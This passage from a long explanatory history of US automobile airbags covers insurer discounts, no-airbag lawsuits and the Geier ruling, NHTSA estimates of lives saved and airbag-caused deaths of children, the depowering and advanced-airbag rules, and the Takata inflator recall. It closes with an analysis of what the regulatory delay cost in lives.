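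This explanation fits the years from 1990 to 1993, when airbags spread quickly although the requirement did not change. It fits the earlier years less well, because buyers could learn from real crashes only after many cars had airbags, and carmakers had installed those to meet a federal deadline. Every new car from 1990 on also had to have a passive restraint. Buyers may have been willing to pay more for an airbag in place of an automatic belt than they would have paid to add one to a car with ordinary belts.

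### What insurers had to gain

Insurers pay many of the medical bills and injury claims that follow crashes, so they save money when crashes hurt people less. Because they set premiums in advance, they keep the savings from a fall in injuries until competitors or state regulators push rates down. The car buyer pays for the airbag. The economists Kneuper and Yandle argued in *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994) that insurers had their own interests in promoting airbags and were not simply speaking for the public.

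There is little evidence that insurers profited from airbags early on, though they may have expected to. In the fall of 1988, both NHTSA and the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported that airbags had made no real difference to insurers' injury costs. Later studies, recounted by Harless and Hoffer (2003) in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag‐Equipped Vehicles*, found that an index of injury claims rose after car models gained driver's airbags. Drivers may have taken more risks because they felt protected, or riskier drivers may have been more likely to choose those cars. Insurers also had to pay to replace airbags after a crash.

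Insurers tried to encourage buyers with discounts on the part of the premium that covers injuries to people in the policyholder's own car:

| Insurer | Date | Two airbags | Driver's airbag | Automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Early 1986 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| GEICO | Early 1986 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Insurance Service Office, for many companies | Late 1987 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| State Farm | April 1988 | 40%, with automatic belts | 20% | 10% |
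| USAA | April 1988 | 60% | 60% | Not stated |

These discounts were too small to persuade many people. A driver who paid $150 a year for this coverage would save $45 a year with a 30 percent discount, and would need 18 years to recover the $815 that Ford charged for the Tempo's airbag. Several of the discounts also gave people no reason to prefer an airbag. GEICO's was the same for any passive restraint, and the Insurance Service Office gave more for automatic belts than for a driver's airbag. Insurers offered the same discount for detachable belts as for non-detachable ones, although their own institute had found that people were much less likely to use the detachable kind.

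USAA made the most generous offer, which included a $300 bonus for customers who bought an airbag as an option. That was slightly more than the Tempo's airbag had cost during Ford's sale. USAA's chief executive said the company was responding to a challenge from James Burnley, Dole's successor as Secretary of Transportation. But the offer came in April 1988, after Ford and Chrysler had made their plans.

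Insurers had more influence through the federal rule. They had sued to stop NHTSA from abandoning passive restraints and worked to keep state belt laws from canceling Dole's rule. They also supported Ford's request to let a driver's airbag count toward compliance on its own. Diane Steed, who then ran NHTSA, said support from the insurers' institute helped confirm that Ford's proposal would improve safety.

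### Lawsuits over missing airbags

In a "no airbag" lawsuit, a person hurt in a crash argues that the car was defective because it did not have an airbag, even if every part worked as designed. The person claims that the manufacturer had the technology, knew it could save lives and chose to leave it out. If a jury agreed, the manufacturer could face the same claim over every similar car without an airbag.

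Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director in the mid-1980s, told Albaum that unless Ford had the people in its cars restrained, "we were forever going to be exposed to problems in litigation," and that the public would see it as a company whose cars hurt people. Fear of lawsuits was therefore part of Ford's reason for offering both airbags and motorized belts. But motorized belts also restrained people and cost less, so this fear alone did not favor airbags.

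According to Abeles, companies settled many suits over cars without airbags. From the late 1980s, however, federal appeals courts ruled that federal law preempted such claims. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000). Alexis Geier had been injured while driving a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. She sued under District of Columbia law, arguing that Honda had been negligent in not fitting one. Honda had complied with the federal standard, which in the 1987 model year required passive restraints in only 10 percent of a company's cars.

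The trial court ruled for Honda without a trial, the appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Dole's rule had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual phase-in. According to a summary of his opinion by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, a duty to install airbags in cars like Geier's would have interfered with both aims and made states less likely to pass seat belt laws. The rule did not address preemption, but the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that lawsuits like Geier's would conflict with the rule, and the majority gave weight to the department's understanding of its own rule.

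Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Justices David Souter, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. They objected to the majority's "unprecedented use of inferences" to find a conflict. The clause in the 1966 Act that preserves common-law liability supports their position, but the majority described Dole's aims accurately. A verdict for Geier would have treated a choice that Dole's rule allowed as negligent.

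*Geier* came too late to affect any decision about installing airbags, because every new car already had two. The earlier rulings matter more. Carmakers could not have been sure of winning when they made their plans in 1986 and 1987, and even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend. But Abeles reports that people filed these suits mainly after 1990, when most appeals court rulings had gone against the plaintiffs and airbags were already spreading quickly.

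The cost of airbags also makes lawsuits unlikely to have been the main reason. At $258 each, airbags for a million cars would cost $258 million, so a company would have to avoid 258 payments of $1 million to recover that from liability savings alone. Airbags also brought legal risks. According to Abeles, carmakers worried more about being sued over an airbag that failed, inflated by mistake or injured someone than about being sued for leaving one out.

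### Separating buyers from the rule

Japanese and American carmakers faced the same requirement but initially chose different devices. In the 1990 model year, a third of American companies' cars sold in the United States had airbags, compared with 6 percent of Japanese companies' cars, which mostly used automatic belts. American companies may have seen airbags as a way to distinguish their cars from Japanese ones. Two years later, the shares were 54 percent for Japanese companies and 49.5 percent for American ones.

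The requirement for drivers had not changed in those two years, and the 1992 models were on sale before President Bush signed the 1991 Act. Japanese companies had a cheaper way to comply but stopped using it, most likely because they were losing sales to cars with airbags.

Carmakers also fitted airbags in light trucks before they had to. No passive restraint rule applied to these vehicles until September 1994, but Chrysler put driver's airbags in some of its minivans in the 1991 model year and in all of them in 1992. When the rule began to phase in, it covered only 20 percent of new light trucks, yet most already had at least a driver's airbag. Carmakers knew by then that airbags would become compulsory in trucks a few years later, which probably encouraged some of them to start early, but they still went well beyond what the rule required.

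By the early 1990s, buyers wanted airbags enough that carmakers fitted them faster than federal deadlines required. It is harder to tell whether demand alone would have achieved this without Dole's rule. The rule gave suppliers the large orders that lowered prices, and it put airbags in enough cars to produce the survivors' stories that impressed buyers.

European countries did not require airbags. Albaum reports that Mercedes, BMW and Volvo had offered driver's airbags there for some time without attracting much notice. Interest grew around 1991, when car magazines began reporting that airbags could save even people who always wore seat belts. By 1995 the industry expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have a driver's airbag, a level the United States had reached three or four years earlier. European buyers wanted airbags without a mandate, but partly because of good results on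 American roads, and their carmakers could draw on an industry that American orders had already built up.

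## How many lives have airbags saved, and how many have they taken?

By NHTSA's latest estimate, frontal airbags saved 70,059 lives in the United States through 2019, including 4,330 in that year alone. The agency also confirmed that airbags killed 296 people, 191 of them children, in minor or moderate crashes between 1990 and 2008. Less forceful airbags and a campaign to move children to the back seat had nearly ended such deaths by 2008. By then, inflators made by the Japanese company Takata were emerging as a different danger.

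### How much an airbag adds to a belt

*Airbags*, Mueller's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives NHTSA's estimates of how much each restraint reduces the risk of death in a frontal crash. The last column applies these estimates to 100 people who would die without any protection.

| Protection | Reduction in risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 |
| Airbag alone | 34% | 66 |
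| Lap-and-shoulder belt alone | 50% | 50 |
| Belt and airbag | 61% | 39 |

Of every 100 deaths that would occur without belts or airbags, airbags prevent 34 if nobody wears a belt. If everybody wears one, airbags prevent only 11, because the belts have already prevented 50.

The effect is smaller when side impacts and rollovers are included. In 1996 NHTSA estimated that airbags reduced driver deaths by 11 percent overall. Drivers of small cars and light trucks benefited, as did drivers who wore belts. But airbags did little or nothing for drivers aged 70 or older, and they had no statistically significant effect in frontal crashes at an angle.

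### How NHTSA counts lives saved

The figure of 70,059 lives saved is an estimate, and nobody can identify the survivors. Glassbrenner (2003), writing for NHTSA, explains that the agency calculates lives saved from the number of people who died, the restraints they were using and the effectiveness of those restraints, rather than by going through crashes one by one.

The first step is to measure how effective airbags are. Kahane describes comparing cars of the same model built just before and just after it received a safety device. The two groups may have had different numbers of crashes, so the comparison also needs deaths that the device could not have affected. Suppose that in frontal crashes of the older cars, 100 drivers died for every 100 front passengers. In the newer cars, which have an airbag only for the driver, 71 drivers died for every 100 front passengers. The airbag would then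 have reduced drivers' deaths by 29 percent, the reduction Mueller reports for drivers in frontal crashes.

The second step applies that percentage to the year's deaths. If *D* people died in seats with airbags, and airbags reduce deaths by a fraction *e*, then *D*/(1 − *e*) people would have died without them. The number saved is the difference, *D* × *e*/(1 − *e*). For example, if 7,100 drivers with airbags died in frontal crashes and *e* is 0.29, 10,000 would have died without airbags, so airbags saved 2,900. If the true reduction were 25 percent, airbags would have saved about 2,400, so a modest error in effectiveness changes the total considerably.

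NHTSA's own estimates have changed considerably. Its running total was 27,022 lives in July 2008 and 28,244 the following January, or about 2,400 a year. The estimate for 2019 is 80 percent higher than that rate, although more than four fifths of the vehicles on the road already had a driver's airbag in 2009. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from a change of method. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) describes how the newer figures combine NHTSA's evaluations of many safety devices for each year from 1968 to 2019. Such an estimate starts from the number of people who would have died in vehicles without any of those devices, so there are more deaths for each device to prevent.

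NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that all the federal vehicle standards together prevented more than 860,000 deaths through 2019. Frontal airbags account for about 8 percent of these.

### Why the 1977 forecast was too high

In 1977, the Department of Transportation forecast about 9,000 prevented deaths a year beyond those that belts were already preventing. The rate NHTSA reported in 2008 is about a quarter of that, and the estimate for 2019 is less than half.

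Much of the difference comes from increased seat belt use. About 20 percent of people wore belts when the department made its forecast, compared with 91.2 percent in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. Using the percentages in the table above, airbags would prevent about 29 of every 100 potential deaths in frontal crashes at the old rate of belt use (0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 11), but only 13 at the new rate. That change alone would reduce the forecast from 9,000 lives saved a year to about 4,000. This part of the shortfall does not represent additional deaths, because belts saved those people instead.

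The calculation probably overstates the effect of belts, because people who get into severe crashes are less likely than others to be wearing them. NHTSA credited airbags with saving 28,244 people by January 2009. Sixty percent of them were unbelted, the group regulators had originally wanted airbags to protect, even though more than 80 percent of motorists wore belts at the time.

The department also expected too much of the airbag itself. At 11 percent effectiveness, airbags could prevent 9,000 deaths a year only if about 82,000 people a year would otherwise die in crashes. In the late 1970s about 50,000 people died on American roads each year, including pedestrians and motorcyclists. The 11 percent is an average for belted and unbelted drivers, and airbags help unbelted drivers more. But even at 17 percent, preventing 9,000 deaths would have required more than 50,000 potential deaths in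 the front seats alone. The 18 percent that General Motors' engineers estimated in 1973 now looks more accurate than the government's figure.

### Whom airbags killed

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists the deaths that the agency's crash investigators had confirmed by January 2009:

| Who died | Which airbag | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Infants in rear-facing child seats | Passenger's | 29 |
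| Children with no restraint or an improperly worn belt | Passenger's | 138 |
| Children in forward-facing child seats | Passenger's | 8 |
| Children wearing lap-and-shoulder belts | Passenger's | 8 |
| Children | Driver's | 8 |
| Adult drivers | Driver's | 92 |
| Adult passengers | Passenger's | 13 |
| Total | | 296 |

These people were all too close to the airbag when it inflated. A rear-facing seat puts an infant's head inches from the dashboard, so the bag or its cover slams into the back of the seat. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in a properly belted seat died of skull fractures and brain injury in California, in a crash that changed the speed of the Toyota Camry she was riding in by less than 10 miles an hour. In 19 of the first 21 infant deaths on the list, the change in speed was 17 miles an hour or less.

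Older children were usually thrown forward to the dashboard when the driver braked before the crash. This happened in at least 115 of the 138 deaths of children who had no restraint or wore a belt improperly, for instance with the shoulder strap under an arm. Of the adult drivers who died, 58 were unbelted and 27 belted. A third of the drivers were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches (157 centimeters), who tend to sit close to the steering wheel to reach the pedals.

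Airbags probably killed somewhat more people than investigators counted, because investigators looked for deaths in crashes that should have been survivable. If an airbag killed someone in a severe crash, it would be hard to tell that the crash itself wasn't the cause.

### A test designed around an unbelted man

The dummy in Standard 208's 30-mile-an-hour barrier test was the size of an average man and wore no belt. A 78-kilogram man traveling at that speed has about 7,000 joules of kinetic energy. Without a belt, he starts sliding forward almost as soon as the car hits the barrier, and the airbag and knee padding must absorb nearly all of that energy.

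Designers therefore needed a large, firm bag that filled very quickly. At the same speed, a six-year-old weighing about 20 kilograms has only a quarter of the energy of an 80-kilogram adult for the bag to absorb, and the child may be leaning on the airbag's cover when it bursts open. The standard had no test with a child or a small woman, so an airbag could pass and still be lethal to them.

The test encouraged forceful airbags but allowed gentler inflation in minor crashes, which GM's two-stage passenger airbag had offered in 1974. When NHTSA asked for ideas on reducing the harm from airbags in November 1995, it described variable-speed inflation as a technology that companies were still developing.

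### Moving children to the back seat

NHTSA first publicly warned parents about child seats and airbags in 1991, two years before it confirmed that an airbag had killed a child. Few parents seem to have heard the warning. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* reports that in 1996, 78 percent of parents still thought it was safe for children aged 8 or under to ride in front of a passenger airbag.

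By then the agency had issued a second warning, in 1995. In January 1996 the agency, the National Safety Council and federal accident investigators brought together more than 180 specialists from carmakers, insurers, police forces and safety groups. Members of the coalition pledged almost $10 million for public education, stronger belt laws and enforcement. They told parents to put children in the back and never to place a rear-facing child seat in front of an airbag. They told drivers to keep about 10 inches between the breastbone and the steering wheel's airbag.

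The campaign worked unusually well. By 2002 only 18 percent of parents thought the front seat was safe for young children. NHTSA also checked where children actually sat, using records of 363,579 child passengers in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah:

| Age | In the front seat, 1995 | In the front seat, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 to 7 | 33% | 19% |
| 8 to 12 | 39% | 35% |

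Few older children moved to the back seat, so education could not solve the whole problem. Some families' vehicles also had no back seat. In 1995 NHTSA extended a policy that let manufacturers fit a switch to turn off the passenger airbag in pickup trucks and other vehicles without a suitable rear seat. From November 1997, owners of other vehicles could ask the agency for permission to have a dealer install a switch.

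### Less forceful airbags

In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the barrier test with a sled test. Engineers mount the car's body on a sled and slow it down without crushing it. The deceleration builds more gradually than in a barrier crash, so the airbag has more time to fill, and a car can pass with an airbag that inflates more gently.

Carmakers acted quickly because one remedy was to put less propellant in the inflator. They also made some bags smaller, folded them differently and set them farther from the occupant. NHTSA had predicted that airbags would lose 20 to 35 percent of their power. It later found that peak pressure had fallen by 13 to 16 percent and pressure rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly.

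The effect appears in the number of children killed by passenger airbags in cars of each model year:

| Model year | Children killed by January 2009 | Deaths per million vehicles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25 | 0.355 |
| 1995 | 62 | 0.539 |
| 1996 | 37 | 0.330 |
| 1997 | 33 | 0.234 |
| 1998 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 1999 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 2000 | 3 | 0.022 |

Part of this decline reflects where children sat, since newer cars had been on the road for less time before the public campaign. But parents can hardly have seated children very differently in 1997 and 1998 models, and the death rate was 72 percent lower in the 1998 models.

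A statistical study by NHTSA compared the redesigned airbags with the first generation, using crashes through 2004. For children up to 12 in the front seat, the overall risk of death in a frontal crash was 45 percent lower with the redesigned airbags, and deaths that airbags caused in low-speed crashes fell by 83 percent. For adults and teenagers, the study found no significant difference in the risk of death. The extra force of the earlier airbags evidently gave them little or no additional protection.

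### The 2000 rule

In May 2000 NHTSA issued a rule requiring advanced airbags. Carmakers began to phase them in with the 2003 models, and all new cars and light trucks had to have them by September 2007. The rule added tests with dummies representing children and a small woman, some of them placed close to the airbag. To pass, a manufacturer could design the airbag to turn off when a child was in the seat or to inflate gently enough not to cause serious injury.

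The rule also lowered the speed of the barrier test with unbelted adult dummies from 30 to 25 miles an hour. Safety groups sued over this change and lost.

Advanced airbags estimate who is in the seat, using sensors that can detect weight, the position of the seat and whether the person is wearing a belt. Mueller reports that a typical airbag now inflates for an unbelted person in a crash equivalent to hitting a wall at 10 to 12 miles an hour. For a belted person the threshold is usually about 16, because the belt alone is enough at lower speeds. The higher threshold also prevents many deployments in the kind of minor crash in which the first airbags killed people.

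Confirmed deaths from airbags peaked at 52 in 1997. They fell to 24 in 1999, 14 in 2002 and one in 2008, even as the number of cars with airbags kept growing. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of the 2004 model year or later. NHTSA then stopped publishing regular counts.

### Could regulators and carmakers have prevented the deaths?

GM warned regulators in 1969 that airbags could be dangerous to children near them, and both GM and Ford repeated the warning later. NHTSA publicized the danger in 1991 but did not require a test with a child dummy until the 2000 rule.

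Carmakers did not act on their own warnings either. The danger to children was one reason NHTSA had given them until September 1993 to develop passenger airbags, yet the 1995 models, released a year after that deadline, had the worst record. Manufacturers had to pass the test with the unbelted male dummy, but they could also have tested with a child dummy and adjusted the design, as GM had done in the early 1970s.

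Defenders of the airbag reply that it always saved far more people than it killed. In late 1996, when alarm was at its height, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, and it had found 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child. By January 2009 the balance was much more favorable:

| Airbag | Lives saved | Deaths caused | Saved for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | 23,127 | 100 | 231 |
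| Passenger's | 5,117 | 196 | 26 |

Airbags have saved more people than they have killed, as their defenders say, but the passenger airbag had a much weaker record at first. Of the 1,664 people saved by late 1996, only 164 were passengers, which is about five passengers saved for each child killed.

Airbags also saved different people from those they killed. NHTSA's estimates of lives saved cover only teenagers and adults. Its preliminary analysis in 1996 found that children up to 12 had a higher risk of death in cars with two airbags than in cars without a passenger airbag. Joan Claybrook's 1979 prediction that airbags would save many more children than they endangered appears to have been wrong for first-generation passenger airbags.

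The net benefit was a good reason to keep requiring airbags in 1996, when removing them would have led to many more deaths, but it didn't justify leaving the design unchanged. The 1998 airbags protected adults about as well and killed far fewer children, mostly because of changes that manufacturers could make within about a year.

### Takata's inflators

The Takata deaths have a different cause. If the propellant in an inflator burns too fast, the pressure bursts the metal canister and drives fragments through the bag at the occupant. This can happen in a minor crash, and sitting properly with a seat belt on gives no protection from the fragments.

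Takata used ammonium nitrate, which is cheap and produces a lot of gas for its weight. Engineers in the 1970s had chosen sodium azide largely for its stability. Ammonium nitrate absorbs moisture, and its crystals change structure as the temperature rises and falls. After years of heat and humidity, the pressed propellant becomes porous or starts to crumble, which crash tests of new cars cannot reveal. Propellant burns at its surface, so the damaged material burns over a larger area at once and releases its gas too quickly.

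Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA had confirmed the 28th American death linked to Takata airbags since 2009, a driver in Alabama whose Honda crashed in 2018. Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* still put the count at 28 in 2026, along with about 400 injuries. Drivers have also died in other countries, including Malaysia.

The recall is the largest in the history of the American car industry. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) reports more than 67 million recalled inflators in the United States and over 100 million worldwide. Many cars have more than one, so the recall covers fewer vehicles, a little over 40 million in the United States.

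Replacing the inflators has taken much longer than redesigning the airbags of the 1990s did, because it depends on owners bringing in old cars. Nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags were still in use around 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. In 2026, twelve years after the recall, CARFAX's records showed more than 4.8 million vehicles without the repair.

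Manufacturers cannot always reach these owners or persuade them to get the repair. Honda recalled a 2002 Accord in 2011 and made more than 300 attempts to contact the person who had bought it in 2008. Nobody replaced the inflator, and it later killed someone in Kentucky. NHTSA reported another death in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under a do-not-drive warning.

Some inflators made by the supplier ARC, like some of Takata's, have broken apart and killed people, leading to further recalls. Mueller warns that counterfeit airbags, which some repair shops install after a crash, can throw out metal fragments or fail to inflate.

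## What caused the delay, and what did it cost?

The federal airbag requirement took effect 45 years after the first patents, but for the first 17 of those years nobody could build an airbag reliable enough to install. From about 1970 to 1984, carmakers' resistance delayed airbags, and the White House and public anger at the seat belt interlock contributed. After that, carmakers installed airbags faster than the law required.

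By a rough calculation, about 27,000 more people would have survived if every new car had received airbags on the schedule set by Brock Adams's 1977 rule. But carmakers planned to meet that rule with detachable belts, which would have saved far fewer people. Passing seat belt laws ten years earlier could have saved more people than introducing airbags earlier.

### 1953 to 1970: no workable device

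In 1936, before the airbag was invented, a conference appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt reported that engineering protected drivers from their own mistakes better than law enforcement did, according to Albaum. The conference asked carmakers to change their designs voluntarily, but they did not. Most people who worked on road safety believed that drivers caused nearly every accident and that cars were already as safe as manufacturers could make them.

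While that view lasted, carmakers had little reason to pay for research on surviving crashes, and no federal agency could require it. Joan Claybrook, who started working in the mid-1960s for a congressman interested in road safety, recalls in Streetsblog's *The Auto Industry Went Beserk* (2020) that there was no such thing as regulating the car industry.

Most of these 17 years do not count as a delay, because there was no working airbag to adopt until engineers had suitable sensors and inflators in the late 1960s. More interest from Detroit carmakers might have produced one a few years sooner.

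### 1970 to 1984: no lasting rule

Technical problems still justified some of the wait. Albaum dates the first feasible airbags to the mid-1970s, and Ford's sensors were reportedly still corroding around 1980. But engineering explains only part of the next 14 years:

| Period | What held up the requirement | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to December 1972 | The deadlines came too soon, and Nixon ordered a postponement | Immature technology and industry lobbying |
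| December 1972 to August 1973 | A court made NHTSA specify a better crash-test dummy | Legal procedure |
| August 1973 to January 1977 | NHTSA set no new deadline, Congress revolted over the interlock, and Coleman suspended the requirement | Public attitudes and politics |
| 1977 to October 1981 | Adams gave carmakers at least four years to prepare | Time needed for production |
| October 1981 to July 1984 | NHTSA withdrew the rule, and the courts overturned the withdrawal | Change of government and carmakers' choice of detachable belts |

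Carmakers had a hand in most of these rows, but they usually succeeded because somebody in power agreed with them or feared the voters.

Regulators also missed chances to reduce the opposition. Albaum suggests that a first proposal covering fewer seats and fewer kinds of crash might have kept the industry cooperating, though he admits nobody can know.

Coleman's demonstration program was a better chance to measure how many lives airbags saved. Carmakers had agreed to it on condition that they could withdraw if the government proposed a mandate, and Adams's proposal allowed them to do so. If they had sold all 500,000 cars and each had been driven 10,000 miles a year, the results could have been compared with the roughly 80 front-seat deaths a year expected in that many cars without airbags, at the death rate of the time. If airbags really cut deaths by 40 percent, they would have saved more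 than 30 people in the first year, too many to attribute to chance. The 14 percent reduction for unbelted drivers that NHTSA eventually measured would have taken about three years to detect.

A trial starting with the 1980 models could therefore have shown by about 1983 that airbags worked, and that the government was promising too much. Adams had good reason to think the trial was another way to delay a decision, but his own rule had not put airbags in any cars by 1983.

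### 1984 to 1998: gradual adoption

The 1998 model year is a misleading end date for the delay, because nearly all new cars had airbags by 1995. A fairer date comes from adding up the share of new cars without an airbag in each model year. In 1990, for example, 74 percent had none, which counts as 0.74 of a lost year. The total from 1985 to 1995 is 7.4 lost years, the same as if no new car had an airbag until 40 percent of the way through the 1992 model year and every new car had one from then on. Passenger airbags reached the equivalent point two years later, and light trucks were later still.

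By this measure, carmakers were only about three years behind where they would have been if they had met Elizabeth Dole's phase-in entirely with airbags. They spent part of those three years redesigning cars and preparing factories. The danger to children was also an obstacle to passenger airbags.

It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to regulation. Across all federal vehicle standards, Simons and colleagues attribute 63 percent of the net benefits to the rules themselves and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Airbags do not fit neatly into either group, because carmakers chose them to satisfy a rule that also allowed a cheaper alternative.

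### The cost of a year's delay

If airbags in every vehicle would prevent *L* deaths a year, a requirement that comes *D* years late results in about *L* × *D* additional deaths in total, however slowly people replace their old cars.

To see why, let *f*(*t*) be the share of vehicles with airbags *t* years after a requirement begins on time. It prevents *L* × *f*(*t*) deaths in year *t*, while the late one prevents *L* × *f*(*t* − *D*). The difference, added up over all years, is

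*L* × ∫ [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − *D*)] d*t* = *L* × *D*.

The late requirement produces the same curve, shifted *D* years to the right. Both curves rise from zero to one, so the area between them is *D* however steeply they rise.

Slow replacement moves the deaths to later years without reducing their number. For example, suppose that drivers replace the fleet evenly over 15 years, that *L* is 3,000 and that the requirement comes ten years late. The delay then causes 10,000 deaths before the requirement takes effect and 20,000 afterward, with 10,000 in the first five years and 10,000 in the next ten.

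*L* is the hardest number to choose. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017, when most vehicles had them. Evans's *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* (2004) calculates that they reduced all American road deaths in 2003 by almost 5 percent, or about 2,000. Evans was a longtime General Motors researcher and a severe critic of the airbag campaign, so his figure is a reasonable low estimate, though many vehicles still had no airbags that year.

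At 1970s rates of seat belt use, airbags would have prevented up to twice as many deaths, or about 6,000 instead of 2,790. The 6,000 figure is probably too high, because many people in severe crashes still don't wear seat belts.

Correcting the forecast NHTSA made in 1984, when few people wore belts, gives another estimate of *L*. The middle of the forecast's range was 6,670 deaths prevented a year, assuming that an airbag alone cut the risk of death by about 30 percent. Replacing that 30 percent with the measured 14 percent gives about 3,100 deaths prevented a year. So 3,000 is a reasonable central figure for both the early 1980s and more recent years.

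The table shows the total cost of three delays, each measured to the middle of the 1992 model year. It assumes that carmakers would have met each rule entirely with airbags.

| Deaths prevented a year (*L*) | Dole's phase-in (3 years) | Adams's rule (9 years) | The August 1975 deadline (16 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (low estimate) | 6,000 | 18,000 | 32,000 |
| 3,000 (central estimate) | 9,000 | 27,000 | 48,000 |
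| 6,000 (belt use of the 1970s) | 18,000 | 54,000 | 96,000 |
| 9,000 (government forecast of 1977) | 27,000 | 81,000 | 144,000 |

The bottom row shows the losses that officials in 1977 would have expected from a delay, but airbags never performed as well as those figures implied. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) found that airbags were also less cost-effective in 1997, based on real crashes and costs, than the assumptions of 1984 implied.

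In a column from about 1989, Nader wrote that airbags would already have saved about 150,000 lives in North America if GM had kept its 1970 promise to install them in every vehicle by the 1975 model year. But vehicles with airbags would have replaced the others only gradually. If that took 15 years, about half the fleet would have had airbags on average between 1975 and 1989. Saving 150,000 people would then have required *L*, the number of lives saved per year with airbags in every vehicle, to be 20,000. With *L* at 3,000, the estimate falls to about 22,500 lives.

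### Cruder airbags and detachable belts

Airbags built in the 1970s would have been cruder than those of the 1990s. If they had been a third less effective, keeping to Adams's schedule would have saved 18,000 lives instead of 27,000.

The airbags would also have killed people, especially children. Passenger airbags in 1995 models killed about 0.54 children a year for every million vehicles. At that rate, a fleet of 120 million would have killed 65 children a year. Fewer children wore restraints in the 1970s, so the number might have been three times as high, or about 200 a year. Over nine years that is roughly 1,800 children, which would reduce the net benefit to about 25,000 lives. GM's two-stage airbag might have done better, but other companies did not have to copy it.

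The estimate depends more on what carmakers would have installed. In 1981, they planned to use detachable belts in nearly all new cars. The experts John Graham surveyed expected these belts to raise belt use by about 10 percentage points. NHTSA's 1984 figures imply that each extra point saved about 100 lives a year, which would mean about 1,000 lives a year from detachable belts. Dole's phase-in came about six years after Adams's, so the total would be about 6,000 lives, less than a quarter of the central estimate for airbags.

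If drivers had left the belts connected as often as Volkswagen Rabbit owners did, raising belt use to 70 percent, the same calculation gives about 38,000 lives. Belt use that high is unlikely, though, because Rabbits had an interlock.

On the likelier assumption, the 1981 rescission did much less harm than its critics thought. It also led to the Supreme Court ruling and so to Dole's rule, which pushed states to pass seat belt laws. NHTSA expected such laws to save about 3,200 people a year even if only 40 percent of people complied. If the rescission brought those laws forward by two years, it may have unintentionally prevented about as many deaths as it caused.

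### Did carmakers cause the delay?

Claybrook has blamed the industry throughout. The Washington Examiner's hostile article *Joan Claybrook, Pig-Killer* (1996) quotes her 1995 complaint that Detroit had failed to "see the human cost of not implementing the airbag." In her 1998 *Statement by Public Citizen President Joan Claybrook on Petition* to upgrade airbag tests, she warned that the industry would exploit any delay or loophole.

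Albaum, who spent years on the insurers' side, agrees that strong opposition from American carmakers "clearly caused" the delay between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. But he does not think the opposition was inevitable, because Ford and then GM had promoted the airbag while it seemed likely to give them an advantage over competitors.

The best evidence for this view is GM's 1970 plan to put airbags in all its cars within about four years. Even if this had taken five years longer than planned, GM would have finished by 1980. Technical problems cannot explain most of the 12 years between 1980 and 1992.

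Carmakers could not have delayed airbags without politicians' help. The carmakers were also right about some things that advocates dismissed, including how many lives airbags would save and the danger to children. Those were good reasons to improve airbags and test them on the road, work that GM began and then abandoned.

### Were the courts to blame?

Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, argue that the delay reflects, more broadly, a distrust in American legal culture of rules that set in advance what companies must build. NHTSA lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges often wanted evidence from cars on the road that a technology was practicable, which the agency could not supply for devices that nobody yet used.

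The same courts readily supported NHTSA when it recalled defective cars. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing new rules in favor of recalls, although Mashaw and Harfst note that vehicle failure causes only a small share of crashes. In their account, companies could exploit this system by contesting everything. They cite secondhand testimony from an opponent of the industry, Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, that an industry executive had explained the strategy as tying regulators up in so many little things that "they never get to the big ones."

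Other scholars doubt that the problem was so widespread. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence did not support claims that rulemaking had slowed and recalls had surged.

Court rulings delayed the airbag less than this theory would predict. The 1972 *Chrysler* ruling upheld NHTSA's power to require new technology, and the agency corrected its faulty test dummy specification in eight months. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit accepted crash tests as evidence in place of road experience. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency's repeal of the requirement.

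The indirect effect of the *Chrysler* ruling was more serious. The ruling left the ignition interlock as the only way to comply, which helped turn Congress against passive restraints. It therefore helps explain the delay, although carmakers had asked for the interlock themselves.

### Did waiting make airbags better?

Some delay was useful, because airbags installed in every car in 1973, as the first binding rule required, would have been unreliable and dangerous. But waiting from 1976 to 1990 did not solve the worst problem, the danger to children. Carmakers greatly reduced that danger only after deaths on the road.

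*A Muddle That Didn’t Have to Be*, a 1997 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that regulators and carmakers might already have had a safer airbag if they had been less hostile to each other.

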